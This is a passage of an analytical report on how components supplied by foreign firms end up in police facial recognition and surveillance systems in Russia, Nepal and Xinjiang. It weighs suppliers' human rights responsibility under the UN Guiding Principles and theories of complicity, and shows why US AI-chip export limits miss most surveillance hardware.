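Moscow's technology has also spread to other parts of Russia. In August 2026 the city's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said that Sfera was used in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted criminals in a year, according to the state broadcaster's report *Sobyanin reports 30,000 detained thanks to facial recognition* (Vesti, 2026). He did not say how many were wanted for political reasons. Police had told Chernyshov that he, too, was on a wanted list.

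Migrants are another target. *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens* (Troitskiy, 2025), a report for the Russian human rights group Memorial, describes government plans to collect more biometric data from foreigners and analyse it with AI. The Russian weekly Argumenty Nedeli (2026) reported in *Facial recognition in the Moscow metro helps detain 140 migrants* that police used the technology to make these detentions within a few hours in late August 2026.

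### American technology in Nepal's cameras

Thousands of Chinese cameras now watch the streets of Kathmandu, the capital of Nepal, where many Tibetan refugees live. *US tech enabled China's surveillance empire*, an Associated Press investigation from December 2025, reports that most of the cameras send footage to a police building near the Chinese embassy. Officers there can follow a protest as it forms, and many of the cameras can recognise faces. Sonam Tashi, a former activist, said that people considered likely to protest are detained before sensitive dates, such as the anniversary of the 1959 Tibetan uprising. In 2018 Nepal's police confirmed in their magazine that they were building a system to predict who would protest.

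AP drew on thousands of Nepali procurement documents and interviews with more than 40 people. It presents strong evidence that surveillance frightens Tibetans, but unlike Masri's reporting on Moscow, it does not trace any named person's arrest to a facial recognition match. The Tibetan government in exile blames the sharp fall in new arrivals on surveillance, border controls and Nepal's closer ties with China.

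Some of the equipment never went through a competitive tender. China gave the Nepali police a $5.5 million radio system made by the Chinese company Hytera. A retired officer recalled that Nepal had wanted it only for its two biggest cities, but China also asked for coverage near the Tibetan border, and Nepal agreed. A donor can therefore influence both which vendor supplies the equipment and where the police use it.

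AP's article describes several quite different American connections. Only one was a current supply of American technology to a system on sale in Nepal, though the headline suggests a large American role.

| US company | Connection that AP describes | What it means for Nepal |
|---|---|---|
| HP | Owned the Chinese video business that became Uniview, until a 2011 deal | Uniview installed Kathmandu's first "safe city" cameras in 2016, when HP no longer owned it |
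| Motorola | Hytera admitted stealing its technology | Motorola did not choose to supply Hytera, and AP does not say whether Nepal's radios contain the stolen technology |
| Intel and Nvidia | Worked with Hikvision and Dahua to add AI to cameras, until US sanctions in 2019 | Older cameras might contain their chips, but AP identifies none |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Hosts Hikvision's online products Hik-Connect and HikCentral Connect | Hikvision advertises camera systems in Nepal that use these products |

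The AWS connection is also the best documented. Hikvision, which sells to the Nepali police and government, relies on AWS for the two cloud products. A template for Nepali tenders requires government cameras to support Hik-Connect, a Hikvision feature, so the buyer may get an American cloud service even if the template does not mention Amazon. But a camera that supports Hik-Connect does not have to use it, and AP did not show that police footage of Tibetans passed through Amazon's computers.

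AWS said that it follows ethical codes of conduct, complies with US law and does not itself offer surveillance infrastructure. That fairly describes what it sells to Hikvision, but unlike a chip maker, AWS provides a continuing service that it could withdraw. Hikvision and Dahua both said they carry out checks to prevent abuse, and Hikvision denied being complicit in repression. Intel has said that it cannot control the end use of its products, and Nvidia has said that it does not make surveillance systems or currently work with police in China. The company that inherited HP's security business declined to comment, and Uniview and Hytera did not respond. China's Foreign Ministry denied working with Nepal to watch Tibetans.

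### When the code in an app misleads

A component can also appear to have had a role that it never had. In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that it had reverse-engineered the police app for Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and found code for Face++, Megvii's face recognition service. The group wrote that the app used Face++ to check whether a person's face matched an ID photo, or to compare the photos on two documents.

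Megvii had told the group on 1 May, the day before publication, that it had no relationship with the platform, and the report included this statement. Megvii also said it did not know why its technology was in the app. According to a May 2019 article in the Press Herald, an American newspaper, Megvii did have a contract to license Face++ to CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, but for services such as paying bills or unlocking a phone. The licence might explain how a developer came to have the code.

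Human Rights Watch initially cautioned that the code might have been left in the app without being deployed, and said it had reached no conclusion about Megvii's relationship to the platform, as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*. On 27 May Megvii contacted the group again and said its access logs showed that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account in the app's code.

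Human Rights Watch then confirmed that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and was "inoperable". In its final correction, the group wrote that Face++ "seems not to have collaborated" in the version of the app the group had examined. It removed the name from its recommendations but said they still applied to any company providing public security technology in Xinjiang.

According to the correction, the code was in the app but did not work. Human Rights Watch did not withdraw its findings about how the platform singled people out, and the correction does not cover Megvii's other products or customers. The United States sanctioned Megvii over Xinjiang that October. The Huawei test had already taken place by then but became public only in 2020.

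The mistake mattered because news organisations had repeated it. ABC News had to update its story, *China is using app to collect personal information on its citizens* (Ordonez and Jung, 2019), five weeks after publication. BloombergQuint's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted that the correction also came while the US government was considering sanctions on Megvii.

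Finding a vendor's code in a program proves only that a developer put it there. An analyst can also test whether the program calls the code and whether the call works, but only usage records can establish how often the police relied on it. For an online service such as Face++, the vendor holds many of those records, so outsiders may depend on the company they are investigating. Human Rights Watch therefore re-examined the code itself before accepting Megvii's account.

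### Data on the facial recognition trade

Individual cases cannot show how common such sales are. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected data on international trade in surveillance AI, particularly facial recognition. They compared exporting countries with each other, autocracies and weak democracies with other buyers, years of domestic unrest with calmer years, and surveillance AI with other advanced technologies.

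China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country, and its lead is larger than in other advanced technologies. Countries with autocratic or weakly democratic governments are more likely than others to import the technology and to choose a Chinese supplier. Economists did not find this bias in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. Something about Chinese surveillance AI in particular therefore seems to attract autocracies, though the comparison alone does not show whether it is price, quality or the seller's indifference to how they use it.

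Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI during or after unrest at home, which also suggests that they use it for repression. In a 2025 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues report that these imports coincide with a broader decline in the quality of domestic institutions. But unrest could lead a government both to buy cameras and to weaken its courts, so the pattern does not prove that the cameras caused the decline. Trade data also cannot show what the police did with a system after it arrived.

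The data sort exports by country, which is their main limitation when applied to component vendors. A product can contain parts from several countries, so American parts could often reach autocracies even if American exports show no bias toward them. A Hikvision camera in Kathmandu that depends on Amazon's cloud would presumably count as a Chinese export.

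## When a supplier shares responsibility for what the buyer does

Intel, NtechLab and IBM all told reporters that they do not control what customers do with their products. That may be true, but under the main international standard for business conduct, a company may still have to answer for what others do with its products. The standard sets much higher expectations for some suppliers than for others.

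### The UN Guiding Principles

John Ruggie, a political scientist at Harvard, spent six years developing the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The 31 principles create no new legal obligations. Under the principles, companies of every size should respect human rights, even where the local government does not. Principle 13 distinguishes three ways a company can be involved in a harm.

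| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do | Remedy for the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own conduct produces the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in providing it |
| Contributing | The company helps or encourages another party to do harm, or does part of it | Stop its own part and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Provide its share or cooperate in providing it |
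| Directly linked | A business partner, or a firm or state body further along the chain, does harm connected with the company's product, without a contribution from the company | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm | Voluntary |

OHCHR, the UN human rights office, explained in 2017 advice to the campaign group BankTrack that a company causes a harm only if its own conduct is enough to bring it about. A component vendor rarely meets this test. A face recognition match, for example, leads to a detention only if the police act on it. For most vendors, the important question is therefore whether they contributed to the harm or are only linked to it.

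OHCHR wrote its advice for banks, but the same Principles apply to technology companies. A company contributes to a harm only if it made the harm more likely, and a trivial or minor effect usually does not count. A bank might contribute by advising a client to cut costs in a way that endangers people nearby. It might also make harm easier by financing a project when it knew or should have known of a serious risk and did nothing to get the client to address it.

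A vendor is linked to a harm only if its product is connected to that harm, and a business relationship with the wrongdoer is not enough. Selling payroll software to the police, for example, does not link a vendor to their arrest of a protester. But the connection can run through several firms, so a vendor can be linked to harm done by a police bureau it has never dealt with.

### Leverage

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party causing a harm. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the official United Nations guide to this part of the Principles, lists several sources of leverage, including contract terms and the company's share of its partner's business. In the invented sale, Alder licensed its face recognition library to the distributor Birch. If Alder's licences bring in half of Birch's income, Birch will probably agree to name its police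 customers. Birch may refuse if they bring in only 2 per cent, and Alder would then have to join with other vendors or offer Birch something in return.

A vendor that cannot gain enough leverage should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would harm people's rights. It may have reason to wait longer if the partner provides something essential that it cannot get elsewhere, but the more severe the abuse, the sooner it needs to see a change. As long as the vendor stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse.

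OHCHR advised that a company may be involved in a harm whether or not it has any influence over the wrongdoer, so lack of leverage is not in itself an excuse. The number of firms between the company and the wrongdoer matters mainly because it affects what the company can do. A component vendor may therefore have a responsibility that it can meet only by refusing to sell.

### How a linked company becomes a contributor

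A company's position can change after the sale. Suppose Alder checked Birch and the project properly, but a newspaper later reports that the police are using Alder's library to track protesters. Alder is then linked to the harm. If it questions Birch, withholds updates and presses for a change, it probably remains only linked. OHCHR regards a persistent failure to take reasonable steps as helping the abuse to continue, though it set no deadline for taking them. So if Alder keeps renewing the licences without raising the matter, it could eventually become a contributor.

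OHCHR also tied contribution to what the company did or failed to do, not just to whether harm occurred. Otherwise, a careful vendor would be treated the same as a reckless one whenever police misused their products.

Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, described a continuum between contributing to harm and being linked to it. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how well it tried to reduce it. Ruggie was rejecting, as having no basis in the Principles, an argument by a group of large banks that they could generally contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as employment practices.

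The boundaries between causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it are still disputed. Debevoise and Enodo's *Practical Definitions of Cause, Contribute, and Directly Linked* (2017), a discussion draft, tried to define these terms more precisely. In *John Ruggie clarifies key terms of UN Guiding Principles* (2017), Ruggie objected that the draft treated conduct that "materially increases" the risk of harm as causing it. That test could have reclassified some suppliers from contributing to harm to causing it. In *A Rejoinder to John Gerard Ruggie and John F. Sherman, III*, scholars who support the Principles also disagreed with Ruggie about how far a company is responsible for contributing to harm.

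### What makes someone an accomplice

The Principles sort companies into categories but do not explain why it is wrong to help someone else do wrong. Philosophers have given different explanations, and more suppliers would be responsible under some explanations than under others.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz starts from the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, no crew member would be accountable for the destruction. Kutz argues that each is accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally did his part in it. On this view, a supplier that joins in a plan to single out a minority is accountable for the result even if the plan could have succeeded without it.

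Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, put more weight on knowledge and contribution. They consider someone an accomplice if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aim. They measure blame by multiplying three factors: how bad the wrong is, how much the helper contributed, and how responsible the helper was for its own act. They add to the total if the helper also shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Because the main factors are multiplied, a supplier that could not have known it was contributing to a wrong deserves little or no blame, however bad the outcome.

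Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be right on balance. Their main example is aid workers who fed refugees after the Rwandan genocide in camps that some of its perpetrators controlled. A vendor might similarly argue that it should keep repairing a police system used for repression because the system also finds missing children. It would then have to weigh the help it gives to repression against the good uses, and could not treat those uses as proof that it was uninvolved.

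### "The part has many uses"

A graphics processor can run a game, analyse a medical scan or help to search for a protester's face, and its maker cannot build one that works only for the harmless tasks. The UN guide gives an example of the same problem, in which clinics use scans to screen for female foetuses. Under the guide, the scanner business may be linked to the harm but has not contributed to it.

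But a supplier may still contribute to abuse by providing a product with many uses to a buyer with a known record of abuse. The same guide suggests that a company may contribute to atrocities if it lends vehicles to security forces that use them to reach the villages they attack. Ruggie made a similar point about general loans. A bank that gives one to a private prison company accused of severe abuses should investigate closely and impose strict conditions. If it does neither, he wrote, it is "squarely in 'contribution' territory".

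This defence therefore depends on the particular sale as well as the product. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use*, a paper from OHCHR's B-Tech technology project, counts promotion, selling and licensing among a company's own activities. A chip maker that advertises its processors for police video analysis has a weaker defence than one that sells the same processors through computer shops. The defence is weakest for functions with hardly any harmless use, such as the Uyghur alert in Megvii's software.

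### "Someone else would have sold it"

If the police can choose among dozens of face recognition developers, a vendor that refuses to sell may lose a contract without protecting anyone. Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, imagined a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical weapons. If he refuses, another chemist will take the job and pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who judges actions only by their results would have to tell George to accept, but Williams thought this ignored what George himself would be doing. A vendor can use the same results-based reasoning to argue that a scrupulous supplier would do less damage than its replacement.

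In many cases, it is not certain that a rival would replace a supplier that refused to sell, as with the foreign software in Xinjiang's police systems. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival would supply an equally good system, and that the police would use either system to detain 1,000 people. The sale then adds 100 detentions on average (0.1 × 1,000). The argument that a rival would make the sale anyway has become stronger in China as domestic makers have taken over more of the market.

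Even if a replacement were certain, the argument would excuse too much. If five vendors could fill the same order, whichever one sold the system could truthfully say that another would have done so, and it would escape all responsibility. Kutz's account rules this out because it does not make responsibility depend on the difference each participant made. Lepora and Goodin count help as a contribution if the wrongdoing might have depended on it, so help still counts when another supplier could have provided it.

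OHCHR's test is more lenient toward a supplier that could easily have been replaced. If a contribution has to make the harm more likely, a sale that another vendor would otherwise have made might not qualify. The vendor would still be linked to the harm and would have to use its leverage to try to prevent or reduce it. A vendor that claims to be more scrupulous than its competitors should be able to name something it refused to build or persuaded the police to change.

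### "The reseller made the decision"

A vendor can fairly point out that it never chose the police as a customer. *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, a brief written by the responsible-business consultancy BSR and funded by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, acknowledges that vendors often don't fully know who buys their products or how the buyers use them. It concludes that vendors need their sales partners to deal with these risks too.

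But if another party's free choice to make the final decision removed all responsibility from the helper, nobody could be an accomplice. The vendor also made its own choices when it selected the reseller, wrote the contract and decided whether to ask for the names of end users. If it paid a bonus for police contracts, it may have encouraged the sale that it now blames on the reseller.

Under the Principles, responsibility also extends beyond the first customer. Ruggie (2016) wrote in a letter about supply chains that a company can be linked to harm through relationships "at whatever tier". According to OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, OHCHR took a similar view in advice relevant to a complaint involving the Swiss bank UBS and Hikvision. OHCHR confirmed that banks have responsibilities for harm done by companies whose shares they hold on behalf of clients, although banks had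 often argued that they had little or no responsibility for such shares.

The reseller has a responsibility of its own. The UN Global Compact's *HRDD Digital and Emerging Technologies and Human Rights* (2026) says that companies that distribute technology should assess how it may affect end-users and reduce the risks to their rights. If "end-users" covers only the people who operate the product, the wording is too narrow for police surveillance, because the people most at risk are those the police watch.

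### "We did not know"

A supplier's best defence is honest and reasonable ignorance of what the buyer does. A company cannot investigate every buyer of a mass-market product, and the Principles allow one with many business relationships to concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. If an abuse was unforeseeable, according to the UN guide, people will judge the company by how quickly and how well it responds.

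A vendor may not know what the buyer does because it chose not to ask. If only actual knowledge counted, a vendor that told its resellers never to name their customers could avoid responsibility more easily than one that checked. The guide therefore warns that ignorance is unlikely to excuse a company that should reasonably have known of the risk. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) reaches a similar conclusion about government officials, who may be responsible for a particular wrong they did not foresee if they should have realised that wrongs of that kind were likely.

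"Should have known" is a vague standard, and hindsight can make a risk look more obvious than it was, so a supplier should be judged only by what a reasonable firm could have found out at the time. By that standard, Huawei, whose staff tested the Uyghur alert, has a weaker excuse than Nvidia, which may not have known that its chips were used in the test. IBM falls in between, because it knew that its agent sold to the Chinese police but said it knew of no dealings with the police in Xinjiang.

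### "So many firms took part that none is to blame"

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson called this the problem of many hands. A camera network can also involve many firms, and each can describe its part as too small to matter.

Thompson proposed asking of each person whether they contributed to the harm and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming only the person at the top, because that excuses subordinates who knew what they were doing, and blaming the whole organisation, because that ignores differences between its members. Thompson's questions also apply to companies. The answers do not depend on how many others took part, so two vendors that knowingly helped to build a repressive system are no less blameworthy when a third joins them.

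Compensation does have to be divided. OHCHR advised that a company that contributed to a harm should provide a remedy in proportion to its share of the responsibility, but offered no formula. It warned that making the only willing company pay for everything would give the others a reason to deny their part in the harm.

Twenty vendors might together supply a whole system, yet each have such a minor effect that none counts as a contributor under OHCHR's test. Under Kutz's theory, they can still share responsibility if they all knowingly worked on a common project, but the theory is less helpful if they sold standard parts to strangers.

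### Three invented suppliers

Elm, Fir and Hawthorn are three more invented companies. Their products all end up with police in the same city, who use them to find and detain members of a minority.

Elm writes a custom program that guesses from a face whether someone belongs to the minority. The specification describes this function and names the police as the customer. Under the Principles, Elm contributes to the detentions, and it may cause a separate harm if it runs the program on its own servers and sorts people by ethnicity itself. Kutz would hold Elm accountable as a participant in the plan. Lepora and Goodin would also blame it heavily, even if it cared only about the fee, because it knew the purpose and made a part that the police could not buy off the shelf. Elm's best excuse would be compulsion. If the state had threatened to close the company, Elm would have acted less freely and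 would deserve less blame, but it should still have looked for a way to refuse.

Fir makes software for analysing large sets of records and licenses an agent to sell it to the police. It knows that detectives use the software to investigate fraud, but it has not asked which units buy it. A year later, a human rights group sends Fir evidence that the police use it to choose members of the minority for questioning. Fir has been linked to the harm from the start, and may have been contributing to it if the risk was obvious when it appointed the agent. Now that it has the evidence, Fir has to use its leverage. It could demand a list of customers and refuse to renew the licences of the units involved. If it ignores the evidence and keeps collecting fees, it is moving closer to contributing to the harm or is already doing so.

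For Lepora and Goodin, the letter greatly increases Fir's blame, because Fir now knows what it is helping to do. Fir's blame is less certain under Kutz's test, because Fir intends to sell software and may not see itself as taking part in a police campaign. One could reply that Fir becomes a participant by continuing to support those particular units, however it sees its own role. But if participation requires a common project, a seller who knows how its software is used and does not care may escape blame too easily. Lepora and Goodin's account handles this case better, since indifference to the buyer's purpose does not reduce Fir's knowledge or its contribution.

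Hawthorn makes graphics cards for computer gamers. A contractor buys 40 of them from a wholesaler and puts them in the police servers. Hawthorn did not know about the purchase and had no reason to notice it among millions of sales. It may still be linked to the detentions, if its cards run the searches, but it has not contributed to them. Kutz would find little or nothing to blame, and so would Lepora and Goodin. If someone shows Hawthorn what happened, it should respond, for example by asking the wholesaler about similar orders, though it could do nothing about the cards already installed. Its position would change if its engineers helped the contractor speed up the face searches, because they would then learn what the cards were for and make them more useful for that purpose.

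### What falls on the integrator and the state

The contractor that assembled the system bears more responsibility than Fir or Hawthorn. It knew the customer, connected the minority's records to the cameras and tested whether the alerts worked. It cannot shift this responsibility to Elm by saying that Elm wrote the algorithm. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that companies are responsible for respecting human rights when they use AI systems that others developed. OHCHR also expects the party most directly involved in a harm to take the main responsibility for remedying it.

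That party is usually the police, who choose whom to watch and detain. They act for a state, and states have binding obligations under human rights treaties that companies generally do not. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a 2026 OHCHR report on AI holds states directly responsible when they use AI in law enforcement and calls on them to regulate the companies that develop and deploy AI or provide its infrastructure. If the state owns the supplier, as it does Huadi and China's big telecom companies, the supplier's abuses may also count as violations by the state.

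The state's guilt does not reduce what a supplier owes. Victims often cannot get a remedy from the government that detained them, so a supplier in another country may be the only party they can hope to get one from. That is one reason to take even a small share of responsibility seriously, but it does not justify making the supplier pay for the whole harm.

The supplier's home government has a weaker duty. According to the United Nations commentary on the Principles, international human rights law does not generally require governments to regulate what their companies do abroad, but it generally allows them to if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction. The Working Group criticised the European Union because its AI Act bans certain systems at home but allows companies to export them.

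## Why chip export limits miss most surveillance hardware

The United States has restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the limits apply only to very fast ones. Facial recognition can run on slow chips, so American hardware can still be used in repressive surveillance systems.

### How the rules measure a chip

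The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs controls on dual-use exports, keeps a list of controlled items. AI chips come under entry 3A090, whose full text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry gives each chip a score called total processing performance:

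total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can carry out per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. An exporter can usually get the result by multiplying the trillions of operations per second listed on the chip's datasheet by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers the chip is working with.

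The bit length matters because a chip can process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

Chip makers often advertise a speed that relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. The export rule is based on the speed without this shortcut. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed of recent Nvidia chips, so exporters have to halve that figure before applying the rule.

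The rule also uses performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could split a fast design into smaller chips that each stay under the limit, and the customer could combine them.

| Control group | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
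| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporters need a licence to send chips in either group to China. The rule covers chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming cards, only if they score 4,800 or more, whatever their density.

BIS introduced these two groups in October 2023, when it replaced its original criteria with simpler ones, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It changed the chip rules again in November 2026, but the main changes listed in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) do not include new thresholds for chips.

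Nvidia's published speeds give the following scores for 8-bit numbers without sparsity:

| Nvidia chip or card | Trillion operations per second | Total processing performance | Licence needed for China? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Tesla P4, used in Huawei's 2018 test of Megvii's software | 22 | 176 | No |
| GeForce RTX 4060, a gaming card | 121 | 968 | No |
| GeForce RTX 4060 Ti, a faster version | 176.5 | 1,412 | No |
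| GeForce RTX 4090, a top gaming card | 660.5 | 5,284 | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| H200, a data centre chip | 1,979 | 15,832 | Yes |

Huawei's testers ran a "Uyghur alert" on the Tesla P4, a data centre card. The card scores about a ninth of the lowest threshold in the rule, so the limits would not stop an exporter from shipping it to China today, though other controls might, depending on the buyer.

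The limits cover some hardware that suits police video analysis. The L4, a small data centre card that Nvidia markets for video, has a total processing performance of about 1,940. Its chip measures about 294 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.6, which puts it in the stricter group. But an integrator can often use gaming cards for the same work.

### The school in Yanqi

In October 2024 the Yanqi Vocational Technical School in Xinjiang, run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, contracted for a "smart campus" system costing 796,900 yuan (about $113,000). Kondi's *Hardwired Repression* describes the contract and notes that vocational schools in the region have drawn criticism as sites of indoctrination and forced assimilation.

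The contract included 15 Hikvision face recognition terminals, of which five were to control access to the cafeteria and ten to buildings. Each terminal can store 50,000 faces and identify a person in under 0.2 seconds. When a student breaks a curfew or enters a forbidden area, the system sends an alert with a photograph and the student's details. It also links records of meals, dormitory check-ins and movements around campus, so staff can follow a student through the day.

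The school also ordered ten desktop computers from the Taiwanese company ASUS. The specification allowed either an Intel Core i5-13490F or an AMD Ryzen 5 7600 processor, and either an Nvidia or an AMD graphics card. A separate video-editing computer was to have an Intel Core i7-12700 processor, an Nvidia RTX 3050 card and 64 terabytes of storage. The school could have avoided Intel and Nvidia parts in the ten desktops only by choosing AMD, which is also American.

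Kondi's main text calls the Nvidia card the RTX 4060 in one place and the RTX 4060 Ti in another. The procurement document, as quoted in the endnotes, specifies the Ti or AMD's Radeon RX 7600 XT. Both Nvidia cards score well below the 4,800 threshold for gaming cards. Nvidia advertises 242 trillion operations per second for the RTX 4060 with sparsity, or 121 trillion without it, which gives a score of 968 (121 × 8), about 20 per cent of the threshold. The Ti reaches 29 per cent.

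The RTX 4060's chip measures about 159 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 6.1, above the strictest limit of 5.92. But the density limits apply only to chips that score at least 1,600, and this one scores less. The card would not have needed a licence under the chip limits even if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres.

Each terminal has its own database of faces and its own matching speed, which suggests that it can recognise students without a graphics card. If so, the American cards in the ten desktops were less important to the surveillance than Kondi implies in saying that the desktops were to handle the facial recognition, and the desktops may have mainly displayed the results or served as ordinary office computers. The terminals came from a Chinese company and went to a Chinese school, so American export limits could affect them only through foreign parts or technology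 inside them. Kondi does not say which chips they contained.

The contract required completion by March 2025, but no public source confirms that the contractor finished the project. Other buyers also wanted parts that the export limits didn't cover. Kondi found Intel processors throughout the data centre projects in Xinjiang's government documents, along with products from Dell, HP, Cisco and others. All the American technology named in those documents was below the limits.

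### How much computing a face search needs

A rough calculation shows why the school had no use for a restricted chip. Suppose that a template, the list of numbers that describes a face, contains 512 numbers of 32 bits each. To compare two templates, the software multiplies each pair of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 1,024 operations. To search all 50,000 stored faces, it therefore needs

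50,000 × 1,024 = 51.2 million operations

The templates would take up about 102 megabytes, which any cheap phone can store.

The software first has to find the face in the picture and turn it into a template, and this takes far more computing than the search. Suppose that it needs 30 billion operations, which would allow for a large neural network. The 51 million for the search hardly change the total. To finish within 0.2 seconds, the terminal has to perform about 150 billion operations a second, or 0.15 trillion. Its chip would need a score of

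0.15 × 32 = 4.8

This score of 4.8 is a thousandth of the 4,800 threshold. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, so a designer might choose one that is ten times faster, but its score of 48 would still be only 1 per cent of the threshold. A terminal with a smaller neural network, or one that uses 8-bit numbers, would need a chip with an even lower score.

A whole city needs much more computing, but not necessarily restricted chips. If 10,000 cameras each capture ten face images a second, the system must process 100,000 images a second. Searching a police database of 12 million people takes about 12 billion operations per image, which brings the total for each image to about 42 billion. The whole system therefore needs about 4,200 trillion operations a second. In theory, 35 RTX 4060 cards could do this with 8-bit numbers. If they ran at a tenth of their theoretical speed, the city would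 need about 350, and no single card would require a licence under the chip limits. These figures leave out decoding and storing the video, but an integrator can also do that on uncontrolled hardware.

To cover most surveillance hardware, BIS would have to lower its thresholds so far that they also covered much of consumer electronics. Apple advertises 35 trillion operations per second for the AI part of the chip in its iPhone 15 Pro. If that figure refers to 8-bit numbers, the phone scores 280, several times more than a face recognition terminal needs, so a speed limit low enough to cover the terminal would also cover the phone.

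### Renting chips abroad

A security service or its contractor can use fast chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country. For many years, the export rules did not cover this. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the rules. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia, for example, that exporters could not send to China without a licence.

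Members of Congress tried to close the gap by law. The CLOUD AI Act, introduced in 2023, would have barred American companies from renting controlled chips to customers in China, but it never reached a vote. The broader Remote Access Security Act would have let BIS require a licence to use a controlled item over a network, as it can to export one. The House of Representatives passed that bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026. Both proposals covered only items that were already controlled, so neither would have affected a police server with gaming cards.

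The administration then used existing powers to issue a rule through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.

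Before the rule, a licence was already necessary to send controlled chips to a Chinese company's own data centre abroad. BIS had reminded exporters of this in May, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The new rule covers data centres that belong to someone else. It applies when three conditions are met:

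- The chips are on the control list. Servers that contain them also count.
- The data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
- The party supplying the chips knows this.

A significant amount means a combined score of more than 12,000,000. The limit also applies to the total across several data centres if they are linked closely enough to work as one.

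Suppose an exporter sells 2,000 H200 chips to a data centre in Japan that plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The rented chips have a combined score of about 15.8 million, so the exporter needs a licence if it knows about the plan. If the data centre signs the Chinese customer a year after the delivery, the data centre's owner or operator needs the licence instead. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule applies to such changes of use even if the company now holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

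Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they may face export restrictions. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies that meet certain reporting requirements are exempt from this last requirement.

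The rule would not affect the school in Yanqi, because its computers are on campus and its graphics cards are not on the control list. Even a police force that rents controlled chips for face recognition would probably stay below the limit, a combined score of 12,000,000. Exceeding that score takes 758 H200s, but the hypothetical city with 10,000 cameras would need only about 21, assuming they run at a tenth of their theoretical speed.

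The rule also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, not on how it behaves. Nepal is not under a US arms embargo, so the rule would not apply if Nepal's police rented chips abroad to track Tibetan refugees, no matter how many chips they used.

### What the limits were meant to do

BIS designed the chip limits to counter threats from hostile states. In the November rule, the government warns that large amounts of computing could help such a state train and run advanced AI models, and use them for weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Restricting the fastest chips and leaving the rest of the trade alone makes sense against these dangers. The passage does not mention surveillance of a country's own people, so it would be unfair to call the limits a failure because they do not stop face recognition.

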